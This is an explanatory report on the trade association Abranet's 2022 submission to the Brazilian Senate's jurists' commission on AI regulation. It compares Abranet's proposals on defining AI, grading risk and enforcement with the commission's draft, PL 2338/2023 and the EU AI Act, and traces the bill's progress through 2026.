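# Abranet's 2022 submission to the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence

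## Who is Abranet, and what was the Senate commission asking?

On 10 June 2022 the Associação Brasileira de Internet (Abranet), a trade association of internet companies, sent a written submission to the commission of jurists that was drafting an artificial intelligence (AI) law for Brazil's Senate. Abranet (2022) asked for a clear, delimited definition of AI, obligations that grow with the risk of each use, and sector-by-sector rules that would not repeat duties already in Brazilian law. It took no position on civil liability, the question of who pays when an AI system causes harm. The commission delivered its draft in December 2022, and the draft became the bill PL 2338/2023. The Senate has passed the bill, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not yet voted on it.

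### Abranet in 2022

Abranet described itself to the commission in 2022 as a non-profit civil association based in São Paulo with national reach. It said it had more than 400 members, working in payments, internet connectivity, applications and content, and called itself one of the main bodies representing the internet's value chain in Brazil. Abranet named no member companies in its submission. Senate staff listed leading members in their entries for many other trade associations, but not in Abranet's, so the 2022 record does not show which firms backed the submission.

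Abranet's stated interest was its members' wish to make the best use of AI in their businesses, but much of its argument concerns smaller firms. It cited Ministry of Economy figures from 2020 showing that micro, small and medium-sized companies account for about 99% of Brazilian businesses and 30% of the country's output, and it asked the commission to write the law with them in mind. The figures cover the whole economy, so they do not show how many small firms develop AI or how many belong to Abranet.

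### Three bills and one substitute

The Senate formally asked the jurists' commission (CJSUBIA) only to draft a single text, a *substitutivo*, to replace three AI bills pending in Congress.

García and Venturini (2024), in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, trace how the three bills came about. Senator Styvenson Valentim presented PL 5051/2019 in September 2019, a few months after Brazil signed up to the AI recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and based it on similar principles. PL 872/2021, also a Senate bill, likewise aimed to set principles and ethical guidelines. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote PL 21/2020, a ten-article bill in the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber held three public hearings on it and passed it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure that let deputies skip the usual stages. Civil society groups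 objected to the speed, the lack of room for participation and a text made up almost entirely of general principles.

Abranet pointed out that PL 21/2020 was the only one of the three bills that defined AI. Abranet's comments on wording therefore address that bill. The commission had not yet published its own text in June 2022.

### From February to December 2022

The Senate's president created the commission on 17 February 2022 and appointed 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters), chaired it. Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was rapporteur, responsible for the report. The same month, more than 50 civil society organisations wrote to the Senate's presidency to complain that it had appointed no Black or Indigenous jurists. According to press reports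 that García and Venturini cite, the public hearings were partly a response to that complaint.

The *Relatório Final* (2022) of the Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal gives the commission's calendar. The commission held its first regular meeting on 30 March, with 120 days to finish. On 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May, it heard more than 50 speakers on twelve panels, for over 30 hours. On 18 May, the members reviewed their progress and split into five drafting groups: concepts and principles; rights and governance rules; risk categories and impact assessment; innovation; and supervision. An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June, with seven panels of mostly foreign academics, officials and advocates.

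Written contributions were also due by 10 June. Abranet's submission bears that date, so it reached the commission on the last day, after the hearings and about three weeks after the drafting groups had formed. In July the Senate's president gave the commission another 120 days, and it continued to meet through the second half of the year. Meanwhile, the Senate's legislative advisers prepared a study of more than 600 pages on AI regulators in 31 OECD countries. On 1 December the members unanimously approved the final report, which contains a draft law of 45 articles. They sent it to the Senate's president with a covering memorandum dated 6 December.

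### The four themes

The commission did not send out a questionnaire with fixed questions. Its work plan set four themes for debate, each with a list of topics:

1. **Concepts, understanding and classification of AI.** What the law should cover, why and how to regulate, and whether to write general or sectoral rules.
2. **Impacts of AI.** Economic benefits, competition, research and copyright on one side. On the other, the grading of risks, uses too dangerous to allow, and discrimination.
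3. **Rights and duties.** Transparency, explanation and review of decisions, human intervention, correction of bias, technical safety, and trade secrets.
4. **Accountability, governance and oversight.** Civil liability, codes of ethics, impact assessments, audits, the choice of regulator, and regulatory sandboxes (trial schemes in which firms test products under a regulator's eye).

Abranet used the same four headings in the same order. It defined AI under the first, discussed risk under the second, the relation to existing law under the third and enforcement under the fourth. It wrote nothing about bias correction, sandboxes or civil liability, which were all on the commission's list.

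Three legal texts recur in the submission. The Marco Civil (Law 12,965 of 2014) is Brazil's civil rights framework for the internet and sets basic rights and duties for users and companies. The LGPD (Law 13,709 of 2018) is Brazil's general data protection law and gives people a right to have automated decisions about them reviewed. The 2021 EU proposal is the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, which defined AI using a list of techniques in an annex and placed heavier duties on riskier uses.

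Abranet cited the two Brazilian laws as a reason for restraint. It argued that where a rule already applied to AI, a new one would be unnecessary and might hold back development. The commission, the Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal, instead used its covering memorandum to praise the open way Congress and the public had shaped both laws, and presented its own hearings and call for contributions as a continuation of that practice.

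### Who answered

The commission reported 102 written contributions, but the Senate's list runs to number 103. Abranet's submission is number 86. Neither total is the number of separate organisations, because several documents are duplicates, some senders appear more than once (the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede has four entries), and number 2 is a collection of twenty academic papers from one research centre.

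The commission asked the Senate's legislative advisers to condense this material. The Consultoria Legislativa do Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), an unnumbered draft, describes their method. The commission wanted the contributions separated into civil society, private sector, academia and individuals, and the advisers added government as a fifth group. They classified each sender by how it described itself in the document or, failing that, by its website. They then picked out passages and arranged them in tables under 16 subjects, including the definition of AI, civil liability and data mining. When a contribution read like an academic article, they looked for passages that touched on the public debates. When a sender had rewritten an entire bill, they kept mainly the parts that fit the 16 subjects.

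The tables label each extract with the sender's group but not its name. Abranet's request for a clear and objective definition of AI appears word for word under "private sector". The advisers named Abranet once in their opening summary, citing its argument that new rules should take account of principles already in Brazilian law. The consultant who signed the note, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, has the same name as one of the commission's 18 members. They are probably the same person, in which case at least one member had worked through the contributions closely.

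The list classifies some submitters inconsistently. The law firm Peck Advogados sent the same document twice, and the list counts the firm once as an individual (number 29) and once as private sector (number 59). The list also counts five other law firms as individuals.

Document 55 is a joint letter from 18 business associations, including the software association Abes, the Latin American internet association ALAI, and bodies for retail, hospitals, health plans and pension funds. The Senate's list of signatories does not include Abranet. The letter is evidence of what a large part of organised business wanted in 2022, but not of Abranet's view on points Abranet did not address.

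García and Venturini counted participation by sector in all three channels. They used the Senate staff's groups for the written contributions and assigned the groups themselves for the hearings and the seminar. They counted anyone with two affiliations once under each, so the totals slightly exceed the number of speakers and documents.

| Sector | Hearings, April and May | Seminar, June | Written contributions |
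|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 (41%) | 11 (42%) | 13 (12%) |
| Private sector | 19 (30%) | 5 (19%) | 37 (35%) |
| Civil society | 13 (21%) | 6 (23%) | 19 (18%) |
| Government | 5 (8%) | 4 (15%) | 6 (6%) |
| Individuals | none | none | 30 (29%) |

Academics had the largest share of the available speaking time, while business made the most written contributions and was the largest group overall, at 31%. If law firms count as businesses, the business share of written contributions was even higher. Trade associations made 32 of the 37 private-sector written contributions but had only 7 of the 19 private-sector places at the hearings. Abranet contributed in writing but had no speaker on the twelve panels, whereas Brasscom (for technology companies), Abes, the banking federation Febraban and the industry confederation CNI all had speakers.

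Both researchers work for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group that sent its own contribution, and Venturini spoke at the hearings. They therefore took part in the process they studied, but their counts come from public lists that anyone can check.

The hearings and the written contributions also tended to differ on whether the law should stop at principles or set concrete duties. By the commission's account, most speakers who addressed the point at the hearings wanted concrete provisions. In the written contributions, the Consultoria Legislativa do Senado Federal found that most private-sector senders praised the principles-based approach of the existing bills, while several civil society and academic senders thought it too weak to work. The advisers placed Abranet in a mixed group, including the research institute ITS-Rio and Abes, that wanted a new law to concentrate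 on what existing law did not yet cover. They did not list it among those who praised the bills' approach.

### What became of the draft

In 2023 the commission's draft became a bill, PL 2338/2023. A special Senate committee reworked it, and the Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

The bill has stalled in the Chamber, whose president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026. He said deputies were still working on the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The Senate's agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes must go back there. Motta also said the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still preparing the report on the bill, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona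 a alinhamento*. By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the elections, according to the trade outlet Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

The latest official notice of the bill's status, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), dates from 1 October and says the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it. In early December deputies passed a different major technology bill. Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026) describes its new rules to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. There appears to be no press report of a Chamber vote on PL 2338/2023 in November or the first days of December. As far as the public record shows, the December 2024 text is still the latest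 version that either house has passed.

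## How did Abranet want AI defined and its risks graded?

Abranet wanted the law to define AI by a closed list of techniques, so that a firm could tell in advance whether the law applied to it. It also wanted duties to increase with the risk of each use. But the list it used as a model covers at least as much software as the definition it criticised, and Abranet did not say who should grade risks or by what criteria. The commission's draft of December 2022 specified both. Since then, lawmakers in Brazil and the EU have stopped defining AI by technique.

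### The objection to an open list

PL 21/2020 defines AI as a computer-based system that pursues goals set by people and can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings. The bill lists techniques such a system may use, but only as examples, which Abranet saw as the definition's main problem. Because the list is open, a technique outside it might still count as AI, and a firm cannot know beforehand whether it does. Once Congress passed an AI law, the firm's duties could depend heavily on that classification. Abranet accepted that examples have an advantage in a field that is still developing, and that the definition followed the OECD's main recommendations, but it gave more weight to legal certainty.

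Abranet proposed copying the structure of the 2021 EU proposal. It would define an AI system as any program that uses one or more techniques listed in an annex and can, for objectives set by people, produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. Abranet took this definition almost word for word from the EU text. It did not draft the annex, saying only that it should cover machine learning, logic-based approaches and search methods, and quoted the EU's version in a footnote.

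| | PL 21/2020 | 2021 EU proposal (Abranet's model) | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logic- and knowledge-based methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statistics, search and optimisation | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Closed list? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the system be able to learn? | Yes | No | No |
| Is content among the outputs? | Not named | Yes | Not named |

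The first two lists cover the same three families of techniques, though the EU annex gives more examples, such as deep learning and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Few methods in commercial use fall outside all three families, so closing the list would have excluded very little.

Abranet did not discuss a more important difference, which made its proposal wider in one respect than PL 21/2020, the text it called too open. PL 21/2020 requires an ability to learn, and the same article excludes automation that only follows preset parameters. The EU wording has neither limit. A program that applies rules an employee wrote by hand would normally fall outside PL 21/2020, but it could count as an expert system under the EU annex.

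Two academic contributors, the AI ethics society Aires and the university PUCRS, made the opposite complaint, that PL 21/2020 was too narrow. They pointed out that it left out rule-based industrial robots, the chess computer Deep Blue and every system that does not learn. Extracts compiled by the Consultoria Legislativa do Senado Federal show that they also recommended the EU definition as a possible basis for a new text.

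Abranet also asked for a "narrow" concept of AI and, one paragraph earlier, for an annex covering "all possible" approaches. These requests are compatible only if "narrow" means sharply bounded rather than small. Even then, the EU's third family includes methods used in ordinary sales forecasts and delivery planners. With a closed list, firms could more often tell whether their software counts as AI, but they would often find that it does.

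The Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal reports that speakers at its international seminar raised two further difficulties. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described two systems that make identical decisions, only one of them with AI methods, and asked whether the law should regulate just that one. Abranet's argument is open to this objection, because Abranet also wanted the law to understand AI through its specific uses. Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, a German law professor, said the EU's annexes and the way they could change created legal uncertainty. One Brazilian civil society group liked the annex because lawmakers could update it more easily than the law itself, but that also makes it harder for firms to rely on the annex when planning products.

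### What others wanted

Business groups disagreed on how to define AI. The technology association Brasscom wanted a narrower definition that excluded automation and clearly separated systems that learn from data from software that follows coded rules. It recommended the OECD's definition. The banking federation Febraban also found the definition in PL 21/2020 too broad, arguing that software is not AI just because it makes predictions or automated decisions. The industry federation Fiesp and the commerce federation FecomercioSP, both from São Paulo state, preferred a generic definition that rules for each sector could later make more specific.

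Two other associations advised against the kind of detail Abranet proposed. ITIC, a technology industry group, warned that technical details in the definition would quickly go out of date. ALAI opposed a definition that prescribed technical details. In the business extracts that the Consultoria Legislativa do Senado Federal compiled on this subject, only Abranet asked for an annex of techniques. The commission did not mention Abranet when it summarised the written contributions on the definition.

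### Grading by use

Abranet argued that risk comes essentially from the purpose and use of an AI system, not from the technology itself. It therefore wanted the law to impose stricter duties as the risk to people's fundamental rights rises. It preferred this to one general rule for every system, partly because it thought compliance costs would be spread more fairly. It asked for risk to be graded case by case, taking into account the particular features of each sector. It also asked for very clear criteria, so that companies, public bodies and non-profit organisations would know how the law applied to them.

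Those last two requests are hard to combine. A case-by-case grade can reflect whom a product affects and whether a person checks its results, but the firm learns the grade only after someone has examined the product. A fixed list of uses lets the firm know earlier, but it treats harmless and harmful products in the same category alike. The 2021 EU proposal, which Abranet cited in support, relies mainly on fixed lists. Clear criteria that firms could apply themselves could make case-by-case grading more predictable, but Abranet did not propose any.

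Abranet's submission also named no high-risk uses and no uses that the law should prohibit, although the EU proposal contained both. It did not specify how many risk grades there should be or who would assign them. Abranet suggested overseeing the classification through national public policies that would bring together different sectors and civil society, but a firm would not know from this whom to ask about its product.

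Other contributors were more specific. Brasscom and the internet-of-things association Abinc wanted firms to classify their own systems. The consumer institute Idec wanted national authorities to list high-risk technologies, and it wanted an impartial assessment before use. Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the research group Lapin named uses they considered unacceptable, including facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Camara-e.net, a digital economy association, opposed bans even for the riskiest uses and preferred proportionate safeguards.

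The Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal quoted Abranet's request for clear criteria in its summary of views on risk. It grouped Abranet with civil society and academic contributors who wanted firmer rules for classification, and contrasted them with business groups that wanted firms to classify themselves or the law to judge risk only in context. This grouping overlooks Abranet's request for case-by-case grading, which was closer to what the other business groups wanted.

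### The commission's draft

The commission defined an AI system as a computer system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers how to reach given objectives by using machine learning, logic and knowledge representation, or both. This definition sets a closed list of techniques without an annex, and is narrower than Abranet's model because it leaves out statistics, search and optimisation. In the same month, December 2022, EU governments adopted very similar wording in their negotiating position on the AI Act and deleted the annex of techniques.

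For risk, the commission required every provider to assess its system before putting it on the market or into service. The result places the system in one of three groups:

- **Excessive risk.** The draft bans subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit vulnerable groups to the same effect, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities. Police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation.
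- **High risk.** The draft lists 14 purposes, among them recruitment, credit scoring, health care, self-driving vehicles that could injure people, and border control.
- **Everything else.** These systems have fewer duties, but the provider must keep a record of its assessment.

A public authority could reclassify a system or add new uses to the lists. Before adding a use, it would have to study the effects of the change and consult the public and the sector's regulator. The draft sets out nine criteria for additions, including the number of people affected and whether the harm can be reversed.

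The commission supplied the list, the prohibitions and the classifier that Abranet's submission lacked. It followed Abranet's principle that risk depends on use, but did not adopt case-by-case grading. For example, the high-risk list includes "applications in the area of health", which, read literally, covers a model that schedules appointments at a clinic. The authority can use the nine criteria to add uses to the list, but the draft has no procedure for exempting a harmless product whose purpose is already on it.

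The commission differed most from Abranet on systems outside the high-risk group. It wanted to combine regulation by risk with regulation by rights, so it gave some rights to everyone an AI system affects. People could ask for information before using a system and for an explanation of its decisions, and they had a right to fair treatment and privacy. They could also contest decisions that significantly affected them and request human review of those decisions. Every provider and operator would need basic measures for data management, security and transparency. Abranet had asked for less regulation of low-risk systems but had not said which duties, if any, should apply to all systems.

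### An illustrative case: fraud detection

Suppose a payments firm with 20 employees trains a model on past transactions. The model gives each new payment a fraud score, and the firm's software blocks payments with high scores. Neither Abranet nor the commission used this example.

The model uses machine learning, so it is AI under PL 21/2020, Abranet's proposal and the commission's draft, and a closed list makes no difference for this firm. The classification could change if the firm instead used handwritten rules, such as blocking any large payment made at night from a new phone. PL 21/2020 would exclude those rules as preset automation, while Abranet's annex might include them as an expert system. Under the commission's draft, the classification would depend on whether applying fixed rules counts as inferring.

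Under Abranet's approach, the risk grade would take into account the consequences of each use. Blocking one purchase is usually an inconvenience that a phone call can fix. Freezing the account that receives a customer's wages is more serious, even if the same model produces the score behind both decisions. A case-by-case system could grade these two uses differently, but a firm using the model could not work out the grades from Abranet's submission.

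Under the commission's draft, the firm would make the first assessment itself. The high-risk list includes credit scoring but not fraud detection, so the firm would probably conclude that its model was not high-risk. That could change if the firm also used the score to set credit limits, or if freezing accounts counted as cutting off an essential private service. The authority could later reclassify the model, and the firm could face penalties if its assessment was false or incomplete.

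Abranet's approach and the commission's draft differ most in the duties they would impose if the model is low-risk. Abranet's approach implies light duties but doesn't specify them. The commission's draft would require the firm to tell customers about the automated system and, on request, to explain a blocked payment, including the criteria behind the decision, within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. The article on explanations makes no exception for fraud prevention, so a fraudster could request an explanation to learn how to avoid detection.

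If the model were high-risk, the firm would also have to document and test it, keep automatic logs, provide human oversight and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. It would have to publish the assessment's conclusions, except for trade secrets. The risk grade would also determine which liability rule applied.

### The Senate's text and the final EU law

According to *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), the rapporteur's report for the Senate's special AI committee, PL 2338/2023 kept the provider's preliminary assessment and the excessive-risk and high-risk categories. Senator Astronauta Marcos Pontes proposed a replacement text that would have measured risk by the probability and negative impact of a system's effects. This was closer to the individual grading Abranet had requested, but the committee's later versions kept a list of high-risk uses.

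The definition changed more. In May 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD (2024), proposed defining AI, without naming any techniques, as a machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The ANPD said it proposed the change because the committee's definition did not mention generating content, unlike the updated OECD and EU definitions. Abranet's 2022 wording had included content because the 2021 EU proposal did. The text the Senate approved in December 2024 follows the ANPD's approach, so it has neither the open list of techniques Abranet criticised nor the closed list it wanted.

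The EU also abandoned the annex Abranet had relied on. The final AI Act of 2024 defines AI by what a system does, chiefly inferring how to produce outputs from its inputs, and its first annex now lists product safety laws. Under its preamble, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. This is close to the exclusion of automation that Brasscom requested in 2022, and it would probably put the payments firm's handwritten rules outside the law. The Act is also clearer than the commission's draft about the firm's model, since it lists credit scoring as high-risk but expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

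The Senate kept the idea that an AI system's risk grade depends on its use. Brasil de Fato (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which could be low-risk for unlocking a phone but high-risk for mass surveillance in public spaces. The bill also restricts real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions, and provides for regular review of risk grades.

Senators argued over individual entries in the high-risk list. In late 2024 Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed removing some systems used in the administration of justice, according to the Senado Federal. Another dispute was over who could extend the list. The rapporteur's text gave that power to a national system of AI regulators, which would weigh the probability and severity of harm. Brasil de Fato criticised an attempt to stop regulators from adding new high-risk systems. A list that only Congress could extend would give firms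 more certainty, but the law would be slower to cover new dangers.

The Chamber of Deputies does not appear to have published its own version of the bill. At a 2025 hearing recorded by the Chamber, a participant proposed making the preliminary risk assessment compulsory and giving the authority up to two years to set a simplified official method. This suggests that the Senate's text had not made the assessment a general obligation. A simplified method would help small firms such as the one in the example, which might otherwise need a lawyer to classify their product.

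The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, said on 11 November 2026 that ordinary legislation cannot keep pace with technology and that AI governance needs flexible mechanisms for frequent updates (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). Ribeiro did not say whether these mechanisms should apply to the definition of AI or the high-risk list. If they did, firms would have less of the advance certainty that Abranet sought in 2022.

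## What rules and enforcement did Abranet want?

Abranet wanted Congress to write new AI rules only where existing law left a gap, and to let those rules vary by sector, risk and company size. It did not say which public body should enforce them, and it proposed no penalties. The commission's December 2022 draft included a central authority that could fine companies and suspend their systems. Abranet did not oppose such an authority until 2024, when it signed two joint letters with other business groups.

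### The case for relying on existing law

Abranet's main premise was that AI needs no new rule where an existing one applies, because it feared duplicate rules and contradictory duties. It also quoted the federal government's AI strategy, in which the science ministry warned that rules for a fast-changing technology can soon become obsolete. That warning is a better argument for short laws that leave the details to a regulator than for no new law, since a regulator can usually revise its own rules faster than Congress can amend a statute.

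Abranet took its examples from the LGPD:

| Abranet's example | What the LGPD provides | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Review of automated decisions (article 20) | People can ask for a review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data | It does not guarantee a human reviewer, or cover decisions in which a person takes part |
| Transparency (article 10) | Companies must be open about processing that they justify by their own "legitimate interest" | Other grounds for processing, such as consent, fall under more general transparency rules |
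| Privacy by design (article 46) | Companies must build in data security from the design stage | It protects personal data, not the accuracy or safety of a system's results |
| Trade secrets (several articles) | Companies can keep trade secrets out of the information they give people | If a company withholds its decision criteria on this ground, the data protection authority can audit it for discrimination |

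The commission's draft would have gone further than these rules. In 2019 Brazil's president vetoed a clause that would have required a human to carry out reviews under the LGPD, saying it would make the business models of many companies, especially startups, unworkable. The commission's draft gave people a right to human review unless the company could prove that such a review was impossible. This right also covered recommendations, predictions and partly automated decisions. In the fraud example, the LGPD already lets a customer ask the payments firm to review an automatically blocked payment, but the firm could use another automated system to do so.

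Abranet acknowledged that the LGPD rules apply to AI only when a system processes personal data. Suppose a water company uses AI to control the pressure in its pipes, working only from pump and valve readings. (Neither Abranet nor the commission used this example.) The LGPD would not apply, even if a failure cut off water to many homes. Consumer law and sanitation rules may cover the failure, but they do not necessarily require the company to test the model beforehand or log its operation. Under the commission's draft, the system would be high-risk if it served as a safety device in the network. The company would then have to test it, keep logs and report serious interruptions to the authority.

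This case is consistent with Abranet's premise, which concerns only existing rules, but it shows that the premise is not enough to determine how much new law Brazil needs. Abranet did not say what should fill the gaps. The software alliance BSA wanted new rules only where someone had demonstrated a gap, and Zetta, an association of digital finance companies, wanted lawmakers first to judge whether extra rules were necessary. The research centres IP.rec and CEPI/FGV proposed that the AI law refer explicitly to the LGPD whenever a system uses personal data, which would reduce the risk of contradictory duties without leaving other systems unregulated. The commission adopted part of this proposal by tying its rules on personal data to the LGPD.

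### Principles without enforcement

Civil society groups worried instead that nobody could enforce the pending bills. Coalizão Direitos na Rede told the commission that PL 21/2020 risked being only a set of principles with no effective way to put them into practice. The research institute Iris found no inspection mechanisms in the bill and wanted binding ones, including impact reports. Academic groups at FGV and Mackenzie pointed out that the bill set no penalties and did not say which bodies could police or regulate AI. The Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal reports that Coalizão Direitos na Rede and IP.rec also warned that a new regulator would have almost nothing to do under such a law.

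Existing law partly answers this criticism, because the ANPD can already inspect companies and fine them under the LGPD, although those powers would not help with the water company. Abranet could have cited the ANPD's powers to support its premise, but it did not discuss how well any existing law was enforced.

### Sector rules and a central authority

Abranet recommended that governance and inspection rules vary with the sector and its risks, because the same technology has different effects in different fields. It called a sector-by-sector approach "an option", which left room for others. The commission of jurists quoted Abranet alongside contributors from civil society, government and academia who also favoured sector-specific rules.

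Sectoral regulation works best where a capable regulator already exists, such as the central bank for payments or the health agency Anvisa for medical devices. It is less suited to a product like CV-screening software, which a developer can sell to banks, hospitals and shops. The Ministry of Economy's digital innovation office suggested a hybrid, in which a national authority would handle matters common to all sectors and sectoral bodies would monitor companies. The office gave priority to sectoral regulators but thought it unreasonable to omit general rights and duties.

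In its 2022 submission, Abranet took no position on creating a new AI regulator. It mentioned only "competent regulatory institutions" and wanted them to publish guides. Most business groups that addressed the point opposed a new regulator. Brasscom rejected a central agency, Camara-e.net predicted conflicts over jurisdiction, and Febraban called the idea premature.

The commission chose a model close to the ministry's hybrid. The government would designate a new or existing body as the authority to issue rules, inspect companies and impose penalties. This authority would be the central body for applying the law but would have to coordinate with sectoral regulators and maintain a permanent forum with them. Sectoral regulators could still run their own sandboxes if they informed the authority.

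The penalties ranged from a warning to a permanent ban on operating a system. Fines could reach 2% of a company's or group's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infringement, the same ceiling as in the LGPD. The new penalties would apply in addition to those under the LGPD and consumer law, although the authority would have to take into account any final penalty for the same act. A company that misused personal data in an AI system could face two fines for one act, the kind of duplication Abranet feared. But the new penalties would also cover systems that the LGPD did not.

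### Small firms and the cost of compliance

Small and medium-sized firms were central to Abranet's case for restraint. It wanted Brazil to produce AI as well as consume it, and considered these firms essential to that aim because of their large share of businesses and output. For both shares, Abranet cited a Ministry of Economy notice whose title mentions only micro and small companies, but it applied the figures to medium-sized companies too.

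Abranet asked for compliance costs to be divided fairly between low-risk and high-risk AI, taking into account a company's size and the "institutional dependencies" it may create, a phrase Abranet did not explain. A small company can sell high-risk AI. For example, a startup with five employees might sell a diagnostic tool to hundreds of hospitals, and a wrong diagnosis would be as harmful as one from a large company's tool. Abranet did not say whether size or risk should matter more in such cases.

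The commission's draft allowed but did not require the authority to set different requirements and communication channels for startups and for micro and small companies. It offered no special treatment to medium-sized companies that were not startups, although Abranet had asked for it. The authority would also consider an offender's economic condition when setting a penalty.

Abranet urged caution about mandatory impact reports, which it thought could burden innovation. It did not reject them outright or say which systems should be exempt. The commission's compulsory assessment for high-risk systems would apply to companies of any size. Qualified, functionally independent people would have to examine the foreseeable risks and benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, the test results and the risk that remained after safeguards. The company would send the assessment to the authority and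 update it throughout the system's life, with some form of public consultation for each update. The authority would put the public parts in an open database.

This could be one of the most expensive duties in the draft for a small developer. Without it, though, regulators and the public would know much less about how a company had judged its own risks. The draft let the authority adjust how much affected groups participated, based on the risk and the company's size.

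Abranet also asked regulators for booklets and guides to resolve gaps in the law, particularly for smaller firms. A guide can save a firm legal fees by explaining a duty, but it cannot create a duty that the law lacks. The commission did not require guides, although it told the authority to study and encourage good practice. It also let companies and their associations write codes of practice, and the authority could treat voluntary adherence as a sign of good faith when deciding penalties. An association like Abranet could write one code for its members, saving each the cost of writing its own.

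Abranet did not request sandboxes, which might also have benefited small firms. Sandbox applicants would need to show what was innovative about their project, what gains they expected and how they would wind it down. The draft gave small companies no priority.

### Trade secrets during inspections

Abranet wanted inspectors to consider trade secrets and intellectual property, and suggested exceptions for them in the law. It did not say whether a company should be able to refuse an inspector access or only to stop the inspector from publishing what it learned. The LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, treats access and disclosure separately, so a company can withhold a secret from a customer and still face an audit. FGV's law school in São Paulo cited trade secrets as a reason to create a new regulatory agency, which could examine a system without exposing its secrets.

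The commission's draft protects trade secrets in the published conclusions of impact assessments, in the public database and in the technical information that companies give about high-risk systems. It has no specific trade-secret exception for inspections or in its article on a person's right to an explanation. The LGPD, which Abranet held up as a model, protects secrets when a company explains an automated decision, so companies would have had less protection under the draft when giving such explanations.

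### National policies and an impact study

Abranet wanted the law to include a structured plan for the national policies it proposed, so that AI would serve the country's social and economic development. It also mentioned better connectivity and wider access to technology, which matter to firms that cannot yet use AI, but it gave no budget or targets. The commission made the authority responsible for promoting and updating the national AI strategy, but included no connectivity programme.

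Abranet's last request was a detailed study of regulatory impact. Abranet did not say who should carry out the study or whether Congress should wait for the results. The Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal required impact analysis and public consultation before the authority issued rules, but that analysis would cover later regulations, not the cost of the law itself. The Senate advisers' study of foreign AI regulators did not estimate costs for Brazilian firms either.

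### The two business letters of 2024

In April 2024 Abranet and 35 other organisations signed an open letter to Congress, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*. They wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields and cooperate more closely. They opposed a central AI regulator with power to make rules and impose penalties. They also asked for an impact analysis covering several sectors before any vote on a general, prescriptive law, and thought it prudent to wait for more evidence.

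The groups presented their proposals at an event on 10 April. Senators and federal deputies attended, according to ABES's *More than 30 entities from different sectors sign an Open Letter* (2024). ABES's *Entidades empresariais e da sociedade civil levarão modelo de regulação de IA* lists Abranet's president, Carol Conway, on the programme as a closing speaker.

The letter makes a stronger case for existing law than Abranet's submission did. In an annex, the signatories listed rules that do not depend on personal data, including Anvisa's requirements for medical software and financial regulations on risk models. But they overstated the LGPD's requirements by claiming that it ensures representative data. The law requires personal data to be accurate, clear, relevant and up to date. A hospital's records can meet that standard for every patient and still include too few Indigenous patients for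 a model to work well for them. The commission's draft required developers of high-risk systems to address such gaps.

Abranet also signed the business comments of 3 May 2024, as one of 24 organisations. In Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), they responded to a new text that the Senate's AI committee had released on 24 April, which had grown from about 40 articles to 70. They welcomed its larger role for sectoral regulators, its certification schemes and its sandboxes. Their main objections on regulatory design were:

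- **Authority.** They wanted regulators to decide collectively, with none above the others, and asked senators to delete the articles on the central authority's powers. They accepted the ANPD's leading role on personal data.
- **Penalties.** They argued that new penalties would punish companies twice for the same conduct.
- **Governance duties.** They considered the preliminary risk assessments, impact assessments and other duties too costly, given that the LGPD already provides for impact reports.
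- **New rights.** They predicted mass litigation, because almost every Brazilian organisation would soon have some AI in its systems. Judges, with less technical knowledge than regulators, would then have to assess those systems.

Abranet gave no estimate of the number of lawsuits or the cost of compliance. Its worry about double punishment is better founded, at least for systems that use personal data. Its proposal for collective decisions would limit the power of any one regulator, but it could leave nobody responsible for the CV-screening software.

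The letters go beyond what Abranet asked for in 2022, when it supported the Senate's initiative and did not oppose a central authority or new penalties. Joint letters involve compromise, so they do not show how strongly Abranet felt about each point. Abranet had not turned against AI legislation altogether. In 2024 it also worked with the research institute ITS Rio on a public consultation, and ITS Rio's *O que queremos da Inteligência Artificial* presents the results as a way to help policymakers create a regulatory framework.

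### The Senate's text and the Chamber

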